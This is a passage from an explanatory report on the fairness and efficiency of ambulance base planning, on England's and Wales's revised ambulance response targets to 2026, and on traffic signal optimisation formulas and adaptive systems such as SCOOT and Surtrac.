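Maximising survivors still favours the larger place. In the earlier example, a town with 80% of calls and a village with 20% share one ambulance. From the town, the ambulance takes 5 minutes to reach patients there and 20 to reach the village. From midway, it takes 9 minutes to reach the town and 11 to reach the village. On the Ontario curve, 9.7 of every 100 cardiac arrest patients survive if the ambulance is based in the town, compared with 4.2 if it is based midway. An eleven-minute coverage threshold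 would have moved it midway, cutting the number of survivors by more than half.

A villager's chance of survival is 0.3% if the base is in the town and 2.8% if it is midway. Researchers have several ways to make a program account for that gap. In each, *uᵢ* is the benefit people in place *i* get from a plan, such as their chance of surviving or of getting a response in time, and *wᵢ* is the weight the planner gives that place.

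- The *utilitarian* rule maximises the total, *Σ wᵢuᵢ*, and ignores how the benefit is spread. Maximising coverage or survivors follows this rule.
- The *best worst case*, also called the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, maximises the smallest *uᵢ*.
- The *Gini coefficient* is the average gap between all pairs of people or places, divided by twice the average benefit. It is zero when everyone gets the same.
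- A *limit on inequality* is a constraint. For example, no place's chance of survival may be less than a quarter of any other's.
- The *Bernoulli–Nash* rule maximises a product, *Π uᵢ^wᵢ*, in which the weights are exponents and add up to 1.

The inequality limit in this list would rule out the town base, where a villager's chance is about a fiftieth of a townsperson's, and allow the midway base, where it is three-fifths. The other rules give the following scores.

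| Measure, using chances of survival | Town base | Midway base | Preferred base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors per 100 arrests | 9.7 | 4.2 | Town |
| Chance of survival in the worse-off place | 0.3% | 2.8% | Midway |
| Gini coefficient among patients (lower is more equal) | 0.19 | 0.07 | Midway |
| Bernoulli–Nash, weighted by person (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.056 | 0.041 | Town |
| Bernoulli–Nash, weighted by district (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.018 | 0.036 | Midway |

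Planners have to combine the Gini coefficient with a measure of how good the service is, because a plan under which everyone waits an hour would get a perfect score of zero.

Unlike a total, the product depends on proportional changes. Doubling a villager's chance from 1% to 2% raises the product as much as doubling a similarly weighted townsperson's chance from 10% to 20%. Weighted by person, the product is still highest with the town base here, but it would be highest with the midway base if the village made more than about 29% of the calls. Under the utilitarian rule, the switch would not happen until the village made 75% of the calls.

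Jagtenberg shows the effect of the weights with a simpler case. An ambulance can stand anywhere on a road of length 1 between two villages, and each village's benefit is 1 minus its distance from the ambulance. If the larger village has 80% of the people and the ambulance stands a distance *r* from it, the product is *(1 − r)^0.8 × r^0.2*. This is greatest when *r* is 0.2, a fifth of the way from the larger village to the smaller one. The utilitarian rule would put the ambulance in the larger village. Maximising the benefit of the worse-off village would put it halfway, as would a product with equal weights.

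The planner's definition of benefit can matter as much as the weights. Suppose that nine in ten patients would survive however long they waited, and that the Ontario curve applies only to the tenth. With the ambulance in town, the overall survival rate is 91.2% for townspeople and 90.0% for villagers. At the midway base, the rates are 90.5% and 90.3%. The proportional differences are now so small that maximising the product is almost the same as maximising the total, and the town base is preferred even when the two districts have equal weight. An ambulance at either base would save the same people as before, but the result is reversed because the survival rates now include patients who would survive anyway.

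A product also becomes zero if any place has no chance. With an eight-minute threshold, the town base covers nobody in the village and the midway base covers nobody anywhere, so both plans score zero. Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning*, had this problem because no affordable set of helicopter bases can reach all of Norway. They instead used an *iso-elastic* rule, which in its usual form maximises *Σ wᵢuᵢ^(1−a) / (1 − a)*. When *a* is 0 this is the utilitarian total, and as *a* approaches 1 it ranks plans as the Bernoulli–Nash product does. Planners can choose a value in between according to how much they dislike inequality.

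With eight bases and a limit of 45 minutes from call to arrival, the utilitarian plan left 13 of Norway's 428 municipalities with no chance of a helicopter in time. The number fell to 12 with *a* at 0.5, to one with *a* at 0.7, and to zero under the Bernoulli–Nash plan.

### What fairness cost

Jagtenberg compared utilitarian and Bernoulli–Nash plans for the Dutch province of Utrecht, weighting each of its 217 postcodes by population. The test used 16 ambulances, each busy 75% of the time, which could be stationed at any of 50 sites.

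| What the plan maximises, as a total or a product | Result of the utilitarian plan | Result of the fairer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage within 12 minutes' drive, fixed travel times | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Coverage within 12 minutes' drive, random travel times | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| Chance of survival | 13.05% | 12.24% |

Fairness reduced coverage by 9.6 percentage points in the first row and 1.5 in the second, although the province and the ambulances were the same. Fixed travel times make coverage all or nothing. A postcode that is 13 minutes from every ambulance has no chance of a response in time, and that zero makes the whole product zero, so the fairer plan must put an ambulance within reach of every postcode, however few people live there. With random travel times, the same postcode already has a modest chance, and the plan doesn't have to improve it. Most of the 9.6-point loss therefore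 came from combining a product with a hard threshold.

The survival rows use an optimistic cardiac arrest curve, which Jagtenberg chose because most ambulance patients have better prospects than people in cardiac arrest. The fairer plan had 6% fewer expected survivors, a nontrivial loss, but the test was set in an unusually overstretched service. When at least 80% of people could get an ambulance in time, the utilitarian and fairer plans were almost equally good on both measures. Dutch services usually reach 95% of their most urgent calls within 15 minutes, so the two objectives would probably conflict very little there.

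Fairness can also come from moving ambulances over time. Suppose one ambulance serves three villages with 50%, 30% and 20% of the people, and each village can be reached only from its own base. The utilitarian rule would keep the ambulance in the largest village permanently, while maximising the product would divide its time among the three in proportion to their populations. Jagtenberg and Mason (2020), in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, applied this idea to a service with several plans that have nearly the same total coverage but leave different places poorly covered.

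Jagtenberg's thesis reports figures from an earlier version of the study. The researchers found eleven good ways to spread 19 ambulances over Utrecht's 19 existing bases, and simulated 5,000 hours of calls under each. The best single plan reached 91.00% of calls within 12 minutes. Dividing the time among four plans, with 19% to 38% for each, lowered this to 90.74%, or about 26 more late responses in every 10,000 calls, but raised the Bernoulli–Nash score from 0.834 to 0.853.

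That is a very small loss, but the calculation omitted the people with the worst service. The researchers removed every postcode more than 12 minutes from all the bases, because including even one would have made the product zero. They also gave a perfect score to any postcode where a simulation happened to produce no calls. A survival curve would have let them keep the remote postcodes, as Jagtenberg acknowledges, and the loss from making the service fairer might then have been larger.

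*Fairness and Efficiency*, a study of a German ambulance service, measured fairness by both the best worst case and the Gini coefficient. City centres tend to get better cover than suburbs because more calls come from them. The researchers optimised one measure and constrained the other, for example by requiring a minimum level of total coverage. They then tightened the constraint step by step to trace the *Pareto front*, the set of plans where improving one measure would worsen the other. They found that the service could make coverage much more equal by giving up only a little total coverage, especially in a metropolitan region.

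Dispatch rules can also be made fairer. In *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity*, Laura McLay and Maria Mayorga modelled the choice of ambulance as a *Markov decision process*, which describes a system that moves between states partly by chance and partly through decisions. The state includes which ambulances are free and the new call's location and urgency. The solution specifies which ambulance to send in each state. The variables are the long-run shares of time the system spends in each state with each decision, which makes the problem a linear program, like the early covering models.

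An equity rule is then one more linear constraint. McLay and Mayorga tested four, two for patients and two for ambulance crews. A rule for patients might set a minimum chance of a prompt response in every district, while a rule for crews might limit how much busier one ambulance can be than another. The two kinds of rule can conflict, because evening out the crews' work may mean sending a rested crew from far away when a busier one is close to the patient.

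Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying trade‐offs in equity and efficiency*, used one program to choose both ambulance locations and dispatch rules for several levels of urgency. On real call data, this gave better results than always sending the closest ambulance, particularly on measures of equity. A service that now sends the closest ambulance might become fairer without becoming less efficient, because its current rule may not be the best for either. Once it reaches the Pareto front, any further gain in equity reduces efficiency.

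The choice of objective can matter a great deal when there are very few vehicles, as with ambulance helicopters in Iceland, which have one base, at Reykjavík. *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) compared the maximal covering model with one that also counts how far people outside the time limit are from a base. With two bases and a 45-minute limit, the covering model put the second base in the north-west and left the east of the country largely uncovered. The other model put it farther east, at Grímsstaðir, a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no facilities for a base.

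The realistic choices for a second base were Akureyri in the north and Egilsstaðir in the east, both towns with airports. Akureyri would bring 94.2% of past emergencies within an hour. Egilsstaðir would bring 88.5%, but it would help people who now have little access to advanced emergency care. Gunnarsson and colleagues accept either town. Choosing Egilsstaðir over Akureyri would leave almost six more in every hundred emergencies outside the hour, a far larger loss than in the Utrecht time-sharing study.

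When Jagtenberg and colleagues asked where to move one or two of Norway's twelve existing helicopter bases, the utilitarian and iso-elastic rules gave the same answer, which included moving a redundant base from the west coast to the north. Their answers differed when the time limit was cut to 30 minutes and two bases could be added. Both rules put one base north of Oslo, but the utilitarian rule put the other near Oslo too, while the iso-elastic rule put it in the north of the country. All these plans assume that a helicopter is always available at the nearest base.

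### Saving the most lives or giving equal access

Felder and Brinkmann (2002), in *Spatial allocation of emergency medical services*, raised a serious objection to equal access. Saving a life can cost much more in the countryside than in a city, because a rural ambulance has fewer patients within reach. As Erkut and colleagues summarise the argument, providing equal access therefore means valuing lives differently in different places.

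The town and village illustrate the objection. For every 100 cardiac arrests, moving the ambulance from the town to the midway base saves 0.5 more villagers but loses 6 townspeople. An authority that makes this move for the sake of equality loses about twelve lives in the town for each one it saves in the village. Someone who cared only about surviving a cardiac arrest, and did not know which of the two places they would live in, would choose the town base.

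But villagers do know where they live, and under the efficient plan the same people lose every time. Both sides can claim to treat people equally, since one counts each survivor equally and the other gives each patient the same chance. Jagtenberg's thesis rejects both extremes. It argues that equal outcomes for everyone are "far from 'fair'" because remote places need so many more resources, and it offers the Bernoulli–Nash product as a compromise. The compromise is reasonable, but as the table of rules shows, the planner still has to decide whether to weight people or districts, and that decision can determine which plan ranks best.

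The strength of Felder and Brinkmann's objection depends on how many calls are like cardiac arrest. For a patient with a broken hip, a faster ambulance means less time in pain on the floor, and a delay of four minutes in town is very unlikely to kill anyone. If the benefit falls in proportion to the wait, the comparison is between the 1.4 minutes that the midway base adds to the average response and the nine minutes it takes off the villagers'. Most emergency calls are not cardiac arrests, so a service could reasonably put more weight on equity for most calls and more on total survival for the few in which the first minutes decide the outcome.

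An authority can also reduce the conflict between town and village by getting defibrillators to villagers without moving the ambulance. The casino study shows what trained people on the spot can do, and using volunteers who live in the village doesn't reduce the town's ambulance cover. This works for cardiac arrest because the treatment is portable, but it doesn't help someone who needs to get to a hospital.

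Most standards in use already permit unequal access. Erkut and colleagues report that the most common North American standards allow 9 minutes for 90% of calls in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. In Germany, the legal limits for reaching 95% of calls ranged from 10 to 15 minutes across the country. Such limits allow slower service for rural patients but still set a minimum standard for them, which a purely utilitarian objective would not.

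### What services have adopted

No ambulance service appears to have adopted any of the survival or fairness models described here. The Norwegian and Icelandic papers are planning studies, and the Edmonton, Utrecht and Rio de Janeiro results come from running computer programs on data from the ambulance services there.

A coverage model came closest to adoption, in a trial in the Dutch province of Flevoland. During several periods in 2015, the ambulance control room there displayed advice from a program that Jagtenberg helped develop. The program used Daskin's formula to suggest sending an ambulance to the base where it would add the most expected coverage. The original version did this only when an ambulance finished a job. Flevoland has few calls, so the researchers also let the program suggest moves when an ambulance became busy, and split some half-hour drives into two shorter moves by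 different vehicles.

Dispatchers made the final decisions and usually followed the program's advice. When they rejected it, they often had information the program lacked, such as that a crew on a long shift had nearly used up the hours it could spend away from its home base. They found the work less stressful, and performance depended less on who was on duty. Response times seemed better than a year earlier, but there were too few calls to be sure. The researchers later founded a company, Stokhos, to develop the software.

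Managers have a reason to prefer a coverage model, because the Dutch standard for the most urgent calls is a 15-minute time limit.

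## England and Wales rewrite their ambulance targets, 2015–2026

By 2015 the eight-minute target for English ambulance services covered almost half of all calls. These were the most urgent calls, classed as "Red". Red 1, about 3% of calls, was for actual or threatened cardiac arrest. Red 2, another 40% to 45%, included severe chest pain and breathing difficulties. Services had to reach 75% of each group within eight minutes, and for 95% of Red calls a vehicle that could carry the patient had to arrive within 19 minutes. All other calls were "Green" and had no national standard.

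Calls to 999 had more than doubled in twenty years, to nine million a year. NHS England set up the Ambulance Response Programme to rewrite the targets and the rules for sending vehicles, and commissioned the University of Sheffield to evaluate it. The university's report was Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*. Two of the evaluators, Janette Turner and Jon Nicholl, had investigated Staffordshire's response times fifteen years earlier.

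### What the eight-minute target made services do

For every call except Red 1, the clock started when the call taker finished assessing the patient, when a dispatcher assigned a vehicle, or 60 seconds after someone answered, whichever came first. In figures from the South Western service, call takers finished assessing only 5% of Red 2 patients within 60 seconds. The clock was therefore usually running before anyone knew what was wrong, which gave dispatchers a strong reason to send a vehicle at once.

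Dispatchers often sent several vehicles and cancelled those they didn't need. Suppose a district has three free vehicles and a dispatcher sends two to a man who has fainted. Three minutes later, the call taker establishes that he needs only advice. If a neighbour's heart stops during those three minutes, the dispatcher has one free vehicle instead of three.

Dispatchers also sent cars to stop the response-time clock, as the paramedics Price interviewed in 2003 had complained. The 19-minute standard was meant to limit the subsequent wait for an ambulance, but it set no limit for one patient in twenty. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for its board, acknowledged that patients could sometimes wait six hours or more for a response or for transport. Much of the delay fell on green patients, many of them elderly and frail, because a service could leave them until later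 without hurting its results on the national targets.

The medical case for hurrying to so many people was weak. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies. It found no higher death rate among those who waited more than eight minutes, after adjusting for differences between patients and services.

### More time on the telephone

The programme's first change, *dispatch on disposition*, let call takers find out more before a vehicle left. A disposition is the call taker's conclusion about what the patient needs. In February 2015, London and South Western began allowing up to 180 seconds before the clock started, instead of 60. Four more services joined in October, while another four continued unchanged as controls.

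A three-minute delay in sending help to a cardiac arrest would be disastrous, so call takers first asked three short questions about breathing and consciousness. If the patient was not breathing, or was unconscious with noisy breathing, a vehicle went immediately. In most services, these questions identified about three-quarters of Red 1 and cardiac arrest calls before the full assessment began. South Western also tried limits of 240 and 300 seconds. The evaluators judged 240 seconds the best compromise because call takers there had assessed 72% of Red 2 patients by then, and longer limits increased the risk to patients whose condition was worse than it sounded.

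Turner and colleagues compared weekly figures from the pilot and control services from October 2014 to April 2016. They looked for a sudden change when the pilots began and a change in trend afterwards, allowing for the season, the number of calls and the hours crews spent queuing at hospitals. This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a hard winter would have affected both groups.

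Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, five showed no significant change and two got worse, both for Green patients. This count makes the scheme look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out effects that were bound to follow from longer assessments, such as later dispatch, and because twelve of the indicators measure how many vehicles each incident used. The evaluators' summary reports a gain on all twelve, but their detailed results show no change in the number of vehicles arriving at Red 2 incidents.

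The best-known result is an estimate of how many vehicles the change would free if all of England adopted it. The evaluators calculated this by multiplying the reduction in vehicles sent per incident by the number of incidents.

| Category | Incidents a week | Fewer vehicles sent per incident | Vehicles freed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 3,570 | 0.10 | 357 |
| Red 2 | 64,995 | 0.06 | 3,900 |
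| Green 2 (less urgent, but needing a visit) | 49,883 | 0.12 | 5,986 |
| Total | 118,448 | | 10,243 |

These are occasions when a vehicle stayed free, and the evaluators warn that they do not translate directly into hours. The number of vehicles arriving fell much less than the number sent, so most of the saving came from journeys that dispatchers would have cancelled on the way. If each cancelled journey lasted five minutes, the saving would be about 850 hours a week, equal to five extra ambulances working around the clock for the whole of England. If each had tied up a crew for an hour, it would equal 61 ambulances. The true figure is probably nearer five, though a vehicle free at the right moment can matter more than its share of hours suggests.

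### Did patients get help sooner?

In the pilot services, the share of Red 2 patients reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points compared with the controls, but those services were also starting the clock later. If a patient waits nine and a half minutes after the call connects, giving the call taker two minutes instead of one before the clock starts cuts the recorded time from 8:30 to 7:30, which meets the eight-minute target.

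The evaluators call the improvement real because the pilot services gave up the advantage of sending vehicles early. Journeys did get quicker. Dispatchers assigned vehicles to Red 2 calls about a minute later than before, yet the median time from connection to arrival did not change, which suggests that the vehicles had less far to go. But the typical patient's wait was no shorter, so some of the 6.6-point improvement probably came from starting the clock later.

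The 95th centile response time for Red 2, measured from call connection and so unaffected by the new clock, fell by nearly three minutes and kept falling. Part of this improvement came from making less urgent patients wait longer, and the median wait for Green 2 rose by about two and a half minutes. That seems a good trade, and the 95th centile for Green 2 did not get worse.

Longer assessment was meant to increase the share of callers whom clinicians could help by telephone alone, but in the pilots it did not. The evaluators suggest that services also needed more experienced clinicians in the control room. No pilot service reported a serious incident caused by the change, which is reassuring, but this evidence relies on services noticing and reporting harm from their own delays.

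### Four categories and a different clock

The programme then replaced Red and Green with four categories. Category 1 was more than twice the size of Red 1, Category 2 covered other emergencies, Category 3 covered urgent problems, and Category 4 covered less urgent ones. A time standard now applied to every patient who was sent a vehicle.

NHS England told its board that a service could meet the old 75% standard while responding late to one patient in four. It proposed a 90th-centile target instead, but feared that the public would find the figure "unpalatable" for the sickest patients because it had to be longer than eight minutes. It therefore added a mean target for Categories 1 and 2. It also made the better argument that a mean counts every patient.

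A mean also removes the eight-minute cutoff that had tempted some control rooms to alter response times. Changing a record from 8:05 to 7:59 used to turn a failure into a success, but now it only takes six seconds off one call among thousands. However, a mean gives every minute equal weight, whereas the survival curves in the previous section show that the earliest minutes matter most.

The programme also introduced the current rule that a car's arrival does not stop the clock for a patient in Categories 2 to 4 who needs transport. For Category 1, the arrival of the first trained responder still stops the clock. NHS England also publishes a separate response time for the vehicle that carries the Category 1 patient, but no standard applies to it.

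### A trial without controls

The South Western, West Midlands and Yorkshire ambulance services tested the new categories from 2016. The first version sorted patients into red, amber and green groups but put too many in one of them, so the programme replaced it with the four categories that October.

No other service sorted patients in the same way, so the evaluators had no controls and could only describe trends. They wrote that they could not call the new model better or worse, "only that it is different". During a period of heavy demand, response times held steady in the three services but worsened in services that kept the old categories. That is mildly encouraging, but the three had volunteered for the trial and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

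Rural patients were among those the old target had served badly. The 95th centile response time in rural areas fell in two of the three services, as did the time to reach hospital. The evaluators also found "clear pressure in urban areas" and called the overall picture complex.

NHS England told its board that the slowest rural responses in the West Midlands, measured at the 95th centile, had taken 5.5 minutes longer than the slowest urban ones. Under the new system, they took 7.5 minutes less than the urban ones. A gap can reverse like this without any rural patient getting help sooner, for example if the rural figure stays at 25 minutes while the urban one rises from 19.5 to 32.5. The evaluators' findings suggest that the gap reversed partly because rural responses got faster and partly because urban ones got slower, as one would expect when a service shares the same vehicles more evenly.

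The board paper also made stronger claims than the evaluation. It described the programme as safe and the new categories as "much better equipped" for peaks in demand. The evaluators said that it was too early to know whether this was the right model, and that services would have to change their fleets before the benefits became clear. Services that had bought cars to stop the clock now needed ambulances. NHS England still adopted the categories nationally in 2017. Waiting for a controlled trial would also have had drawbacks, because it would have prolonged the problems the old target was causing.

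### The long waits of 2022 and after

In December 2022 the average Category 2 response in England took more than an hour and a half, about five times the 18-minute standard. The new target had not kept ambulances available in a crisis, but it measured how long the waits had become, which a threshold target would not have done.

Demand does not explain all of the change. Services answered about 30,000 calls a day in June 2026, roughly as many as in June 2022. AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data to June 2026* (2026) gives an average answering time of seven seconds, 36 seconds faster than in June 2022.

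Ambulance responses are slow in large part because crews must wait at hospitals until staff can take over their patients. Services lost 606,000 hours this way in 2016. In November 2025 the average handover took just over 30 minutes, more than eight minutes less than a year earlier, according to NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations. The average Category 2 response improved by almost ten minutes over the same year. Shorter handovers free ambulances sooner for other calls, although these figures do not prove that they caused the faster responses.

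In July 2026 crews took 388,469 patients to emergency departments, and the average handover lasted 28 minutes. Handovers took about 182,000 hours in total, equivalent to 245 ambulances standing outside hospitals day and night all month. Some of this time is unavoidable. The delays are also very uneven, and AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data to December 2025* (2026) attributes all delays of more than three hours to a handful of trusts.

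The response clock for the patient in the ambulance stopped when the crew arrived, so this waiting appears instead in the response time of whoever calls next. NHS England publishes handover times separately, so the wait is no longer hidden, but an ambulance manager under pressure to meet the Category 2 standard has limited control over crowding at the hospital.

NHS England responded to the crisis by temporarily relaxing the Category 2 target from an average response time of 18 minutes to 30. Services still missed the target in November 2025, when the average was 32 minutes 46 seconds. NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026) records an average of 24 minutes 27 seconds in April 2026, the fastest in five years, even though it was the busiest April since the current records began in 2017.

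The improvement did not last through the summer. The Category 1 average rose from 7 minutes 40 seconds in April to 8 minutes 5 seconds in June, during a heatwave, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) for June. The table compares the permanent standards with July's results, which are from the *Statistical Note* (2026) of 13 August. Times are in hours, minutes and seconds.

| Category | Mean: standard | Mean: July 2026 | 90th centile: standard | 90th centile: July 2026 |
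|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first responder | 0:07:00 | 0:08:00 | 0:15:00 | 0:14:23 |
| 1, vehicle that carries the patient | None | 0:09:41 | None | 0:17:21 |
| 2 | 0:18:00 | 0:29:49 | 0:40:00 | 1:00:39 |
| 3 | None | 1:51:27 | 2:00:00 | 4:19:33 |
| 4 | None | 2:24:42 | 3:00:00 | 5:36:41 |

Category 2 responses met the relaxed goal by 11 seconds, while one patient in ten waited more than an hour. In Category 1, services have met the 90th centile standard every month since December 2024 but have not met the standard for the mean since April 2021. Very long waits are therefore fairly rare for the sickest patients, but the average response is about a minute too slow.

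Paramedics once described waiting an hour alone with a dying patient. The second row shows that the vehicle that carries the patient now arrives, on average, less than two minutes after the average first response. The two averages cover slightly different groups, because some patients are not transported, and they cannot rule out a few very long waits. But they suggest that the previously hidden wait for transport has become small for the most urgent cases.

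For Categories 2 to 4, the clock can now start up to four minutes after the call connects, up from one minute under the old rules. The published average excludes this time, so a Category 2 patient in July could have waited almost 34 minutes from connection and still have matched it. The extra minutes before the clock starts may well be justified.

The pressure continued into October, when Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Bedfordians urged to choose services wisely as ambulance demand breaks records* that record demand and handover delays were slowing ambulances in the East of England.

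### Half the incidents in one category

Category 2 accounted for 389,865 of the 789,214 incidents in April 2026, or 49%. The 2017 board paper warned against returning to a single demanding target for nearly half of all calls. The Category 2 standard allows more than twice as long as the old eight-minute target but covers about the same share of patients, and services have been missing it by a wide margin.

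One way to change the measure is to divide Category 2, so that a suspected heart attack no longer has the same standard as a problem that could safely wait an hour. The trial results gave early grounds for this. The share of calls in Category 2 ranged from 42% to 56% among the three services. Turner and colleagues attributed this mainly to the services' use of two different systems for questioning callers, and saw room to refine the sorting.

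The objection to narrowing Category 2 is that call takers may not be able to tell which patients belong in it. The trial tried to separate people who needed only a visit from people who needed transport, but crews took a substantial share of both groups to hospital. A narrower category would help the patients who stayed in it but could seriously harm anyone a call taker wrongly left out. English services have dealt with this partly by having clinicians phone some of the less urgent Category 2 patients before sending an ambulance.

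That practice makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose 90 patients wait 25 minutes for an ambulance and ten less urgent ones wait an hour, for a mean of 28.5 minutes. If clinicians settle those ten cases by telephone, the mean falls to 25 even if no ambulance arrives sooner. The ten spared journeys would also free vehicles for other people, so the improvement would be partly real. Services closed a record 20.2% of all incidents by telephone in June 2026. To interpret a falling average, one would need to know how many of those callers rang back or later became seriously ill. In the pilots of 2015 and 2016, the rate of repeat calls did not change.

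Another way is to measure the whole path to treatment. In March 2026 stroke patients in England reached hospital an average of 88 minutes after the call, and those who received clot-dissolving drugs got them an average of 60 minutes after arriving. Cutting the ambulance's response from 30 minutes to 18 would take 12 minutes off a path of roughly two and a half hours. That would help, but time at the scene, the journey and delays at the hospital together matter more. NHS England already publishes these figures, along with survival after cardiac arrest. Turner and colleagues wanted such measures to replace at least some of the response times, but so far NHS England has only published them alongside the response times.

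### Wales measures restarted hearts

Wales dropped most of its time targets in October 2015, keeping an eight-minute target only for immediately life-threatening calls. In July 2025 the Welsh Government dropped that target too. It created a "purple" category for patients whose heart or breathing has stopped, and a new "red" category for those at high risk of either, such as people with major injuries. The main measure for purple calls is the share of patients whose heartbeat is restored and continues until they reach hospital. The service also aims for a median response time of six to eight minutes in both categories.

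The heartbeat measure reflects help that a response time leaves out. The score improves when a call handler talks a neighbour through chest compressions, when a volunteer brings a defibrillator, or when the crew is well trained. Sending a car without useful equipment does not improve it.

The median is a weaker safeguard than England's pair of measures. Moving vehicles from the outskirts to the centre can improve the median while the slowest patients wait longer, as in the example of ten invented response times near the start. In a country with as much thinly populated land as Wales, a median target alone would reward that move. It needs a second measure, such as a limit on the 90th centile or on the longest waits, and managers have to take that limit as seriously as the median.

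A restored heartbeat is also a proxy for survival. In Staffordshire in 1999, far more patients reached hospital with a pulse than lived to go home. The percentage of attempts that restore a heartbeat also depends on whom crews try to revive. If they attempt 100 resuscitations and restore 20 heartbeats, the figure is 20%. If they stop attempting 20 hopeless cases, which may be humane, the figure rises to 25%, though no more patients survive.

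Chance makes short-term results hard to interpret. If crews attempted 250 resuscitations a month and the true success rate were 20%, the monthly figure would often vary between 15% and 25% with no change in the service. Over a year of 3,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 18.5% to 21.5%. Even a clear rise over several years could come from more bystanders knowing how to give chest compressions. A fair test of the Welsh change would therefore follow patients until they left hospital and record what had happened before the ambulance arrived.

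## Traffic signals that minimise vehicle delay, 1958–2020

Managers who have to meet an ambulance target can change how they grade a call or when they start the clock. Traffic engineers have fewer such options, because a formula or program calculates signal timings directly from traffic counts. The usual objective is to minimise total vehicle delay, the extra time drivers take to get through a junction because of the signal.

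The British researcher F. V. Webster published the best-known formula for this delay in 1958. Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, give the average in seconds per vehicle as:

*d = c(1 − g/c)² / [2(1 − xg/c)] + x² / [2q(1 − x)] − 0.65(c/q²)^(1/3) × x^(2 + 5g/c)*

Here *c* is the length of the signal cycle, *g* is the green time on one approach and *q* is the number of vehicles arriving there each second. The *degree of saturation*, *x*, is the traffic on the approach as a share of the maximum its green time can let through. The first term is the delay if vehicles arrived at even intervals. The second allows for random bunching and grows without limit as *x* approaches 1. The third is a correction that Webster fitted to simulations, and it usually reduces the estimate by about a tenth.

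Webster also worked out which cycle length roughly minimises the delay. Cannell and Gardner (1996), in *The Use of Traffic Signals in Developing Cities*, give the best cycle for an isolated junction as:

*C₀ = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)*

*L* is the number of seconds lost to changeovers in each cycle. Each approach has a flow factor *y*, which is its arrival rate divided by the rate at which its queue moves off during green. *Y* is the sum of the flow factors for the busiest approach in each stage. Engineers then divide the green time in proportion to *y*.

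Suppose a junction loses 10 seconds per cycle, and *y* is 0.6 for the main road and 0.15 for the side road. The best cycle is 20/0.25, or 80 seconds, which leaves 70 seconds of green. Each road has one lane, and a queue moves off at one vehicle every two seconds.

| | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per hour | 1,080 | 270 |
| Green time per cycle (seconds) | 56 | 14 |
| Degree of saturation | 86% | 86% |
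| Average delay (seconds) | 15 | 56 |

The formula gives every vehicle the same weight, yet the average driver on the side road waits nearly four times as long as the average driver on the main road. Giving the side road more green time would help 270 drivers an hour and delay 1,080 on the main road.

### How adaptive systems choose timings

If traffic at this junction fell by half, the best cycle would be 32 seconds. A fixed plan would stay at 80 seconds until someone counted the traffic again, which in many towns takes years. Adaptive systems adjust the cycle continuously.

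*SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes a system that Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory (later TRL) began developing in 1973. Detectors well upstream of each junction register approaching vehicles, and a central computer predicts the queue at every stop line. SCOOT minimises the sum of the average queues. This is equivalent to minimising delay, since ten vehicles queuing for a minute add up to ten vehicle-minutes. To save fuel, engineers can add a penalty for each time a vehicle stops. They can add another for queues likely to block the junction behind.

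SCOOT changes the timings in small steps:

- A few seconds before each signal change, it decides whether to make the change earlier, later or on schedule, so as to minimise the highest degree of saturation at the junction.
- Once a cycle, it considers shifting the junction's timings relative to its neighbours', so that groups of vehicles meet fewer red lights.
- Every two and a half minutes or more, it can lengthen or shorten the cycle for a whole area, aiming to keep the busiest junction about 90% saturated.

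SCATS, which comes from Sydney, also adjusts green times, cycle lengths and the links between junctions, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* says that it aims to equalise the degree of saturation on conflicting approaches. Equally saturated approaches can still have different waits. In the worked example, both roads are 86% saturated, but their average delays are 15 and 56 seconds. The system operates at more than 60,000 junctions, according to SCATS's *Move Smarter*.

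Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, runs a separate program at each junction instead of using a central computer. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) explains that each program groups approaching vehicles into clusters and treats each cluster as a job for a machine that can do one job at a time. The program searches for the order of jobs that gives the least total vehicle delay, and revises its schedule as often as once a second. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect.

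Suppose twelve cars are approaching on the main road and one is waiting on the side road. Letting the twelve go first might delay the lone driver by 24 seconds. Letting the lone driver go first might delay each of the twelve by eight seconds, a total of 96, so the program makes the lone driver wait. If another large group follows, the same calculation can make that driver wait again. The driver's main protection is then the signal controller's limit on how long a light can stay green, and Smith and colleagues lengthened those limits for their trial.

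*Max-pressure* control uses only the queues around each junction. In its basic form, it takes the queue for each movement, subtracts the queue on the road ahead, and multiplies the result by the rate at which vehicles can move off. It gives green to the set of movements with the highest total. If vehicles move off at the same rate on both roads, a main road with twelve vehicles waiting and four ahead scores 8, and a side road with three waiting and none ahead scores 3, so the main road goes first. Some signals trained by reinforcement learning use a similar score as their reward.

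Max-pressure is attractive because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Xu and Levin note in *Ped-MP* that researchers have proved it maximises the traffic a network can carry and keeps queues from growing indefinitely whenever that is possible. But someone in a stable queue can still wait a very long time. In the basic version, which has no fixed cycle, a single car on a side road has a pressure of only 1 and may wait until the main road is almost clear.

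### Pedestrians, bus passengers and quiet side roads

In *Provision for all* (2011), Jackman and Hutt of TRL wrote that SCOOT's core program "does not consider pedestrians in its optimisation". The program ran the crossing stage at whatever point in the cycle delayed vehicles least.

The cost to pedestrians is easy to calculate. If the cycle lasts *c* seconds and the walk signal *w*, someone who arrives at random has a probability of *(c − w)/c* of having just missed it, and then waits *(c − w)/2* seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives:

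*average wait = (c − w)² / 2c*

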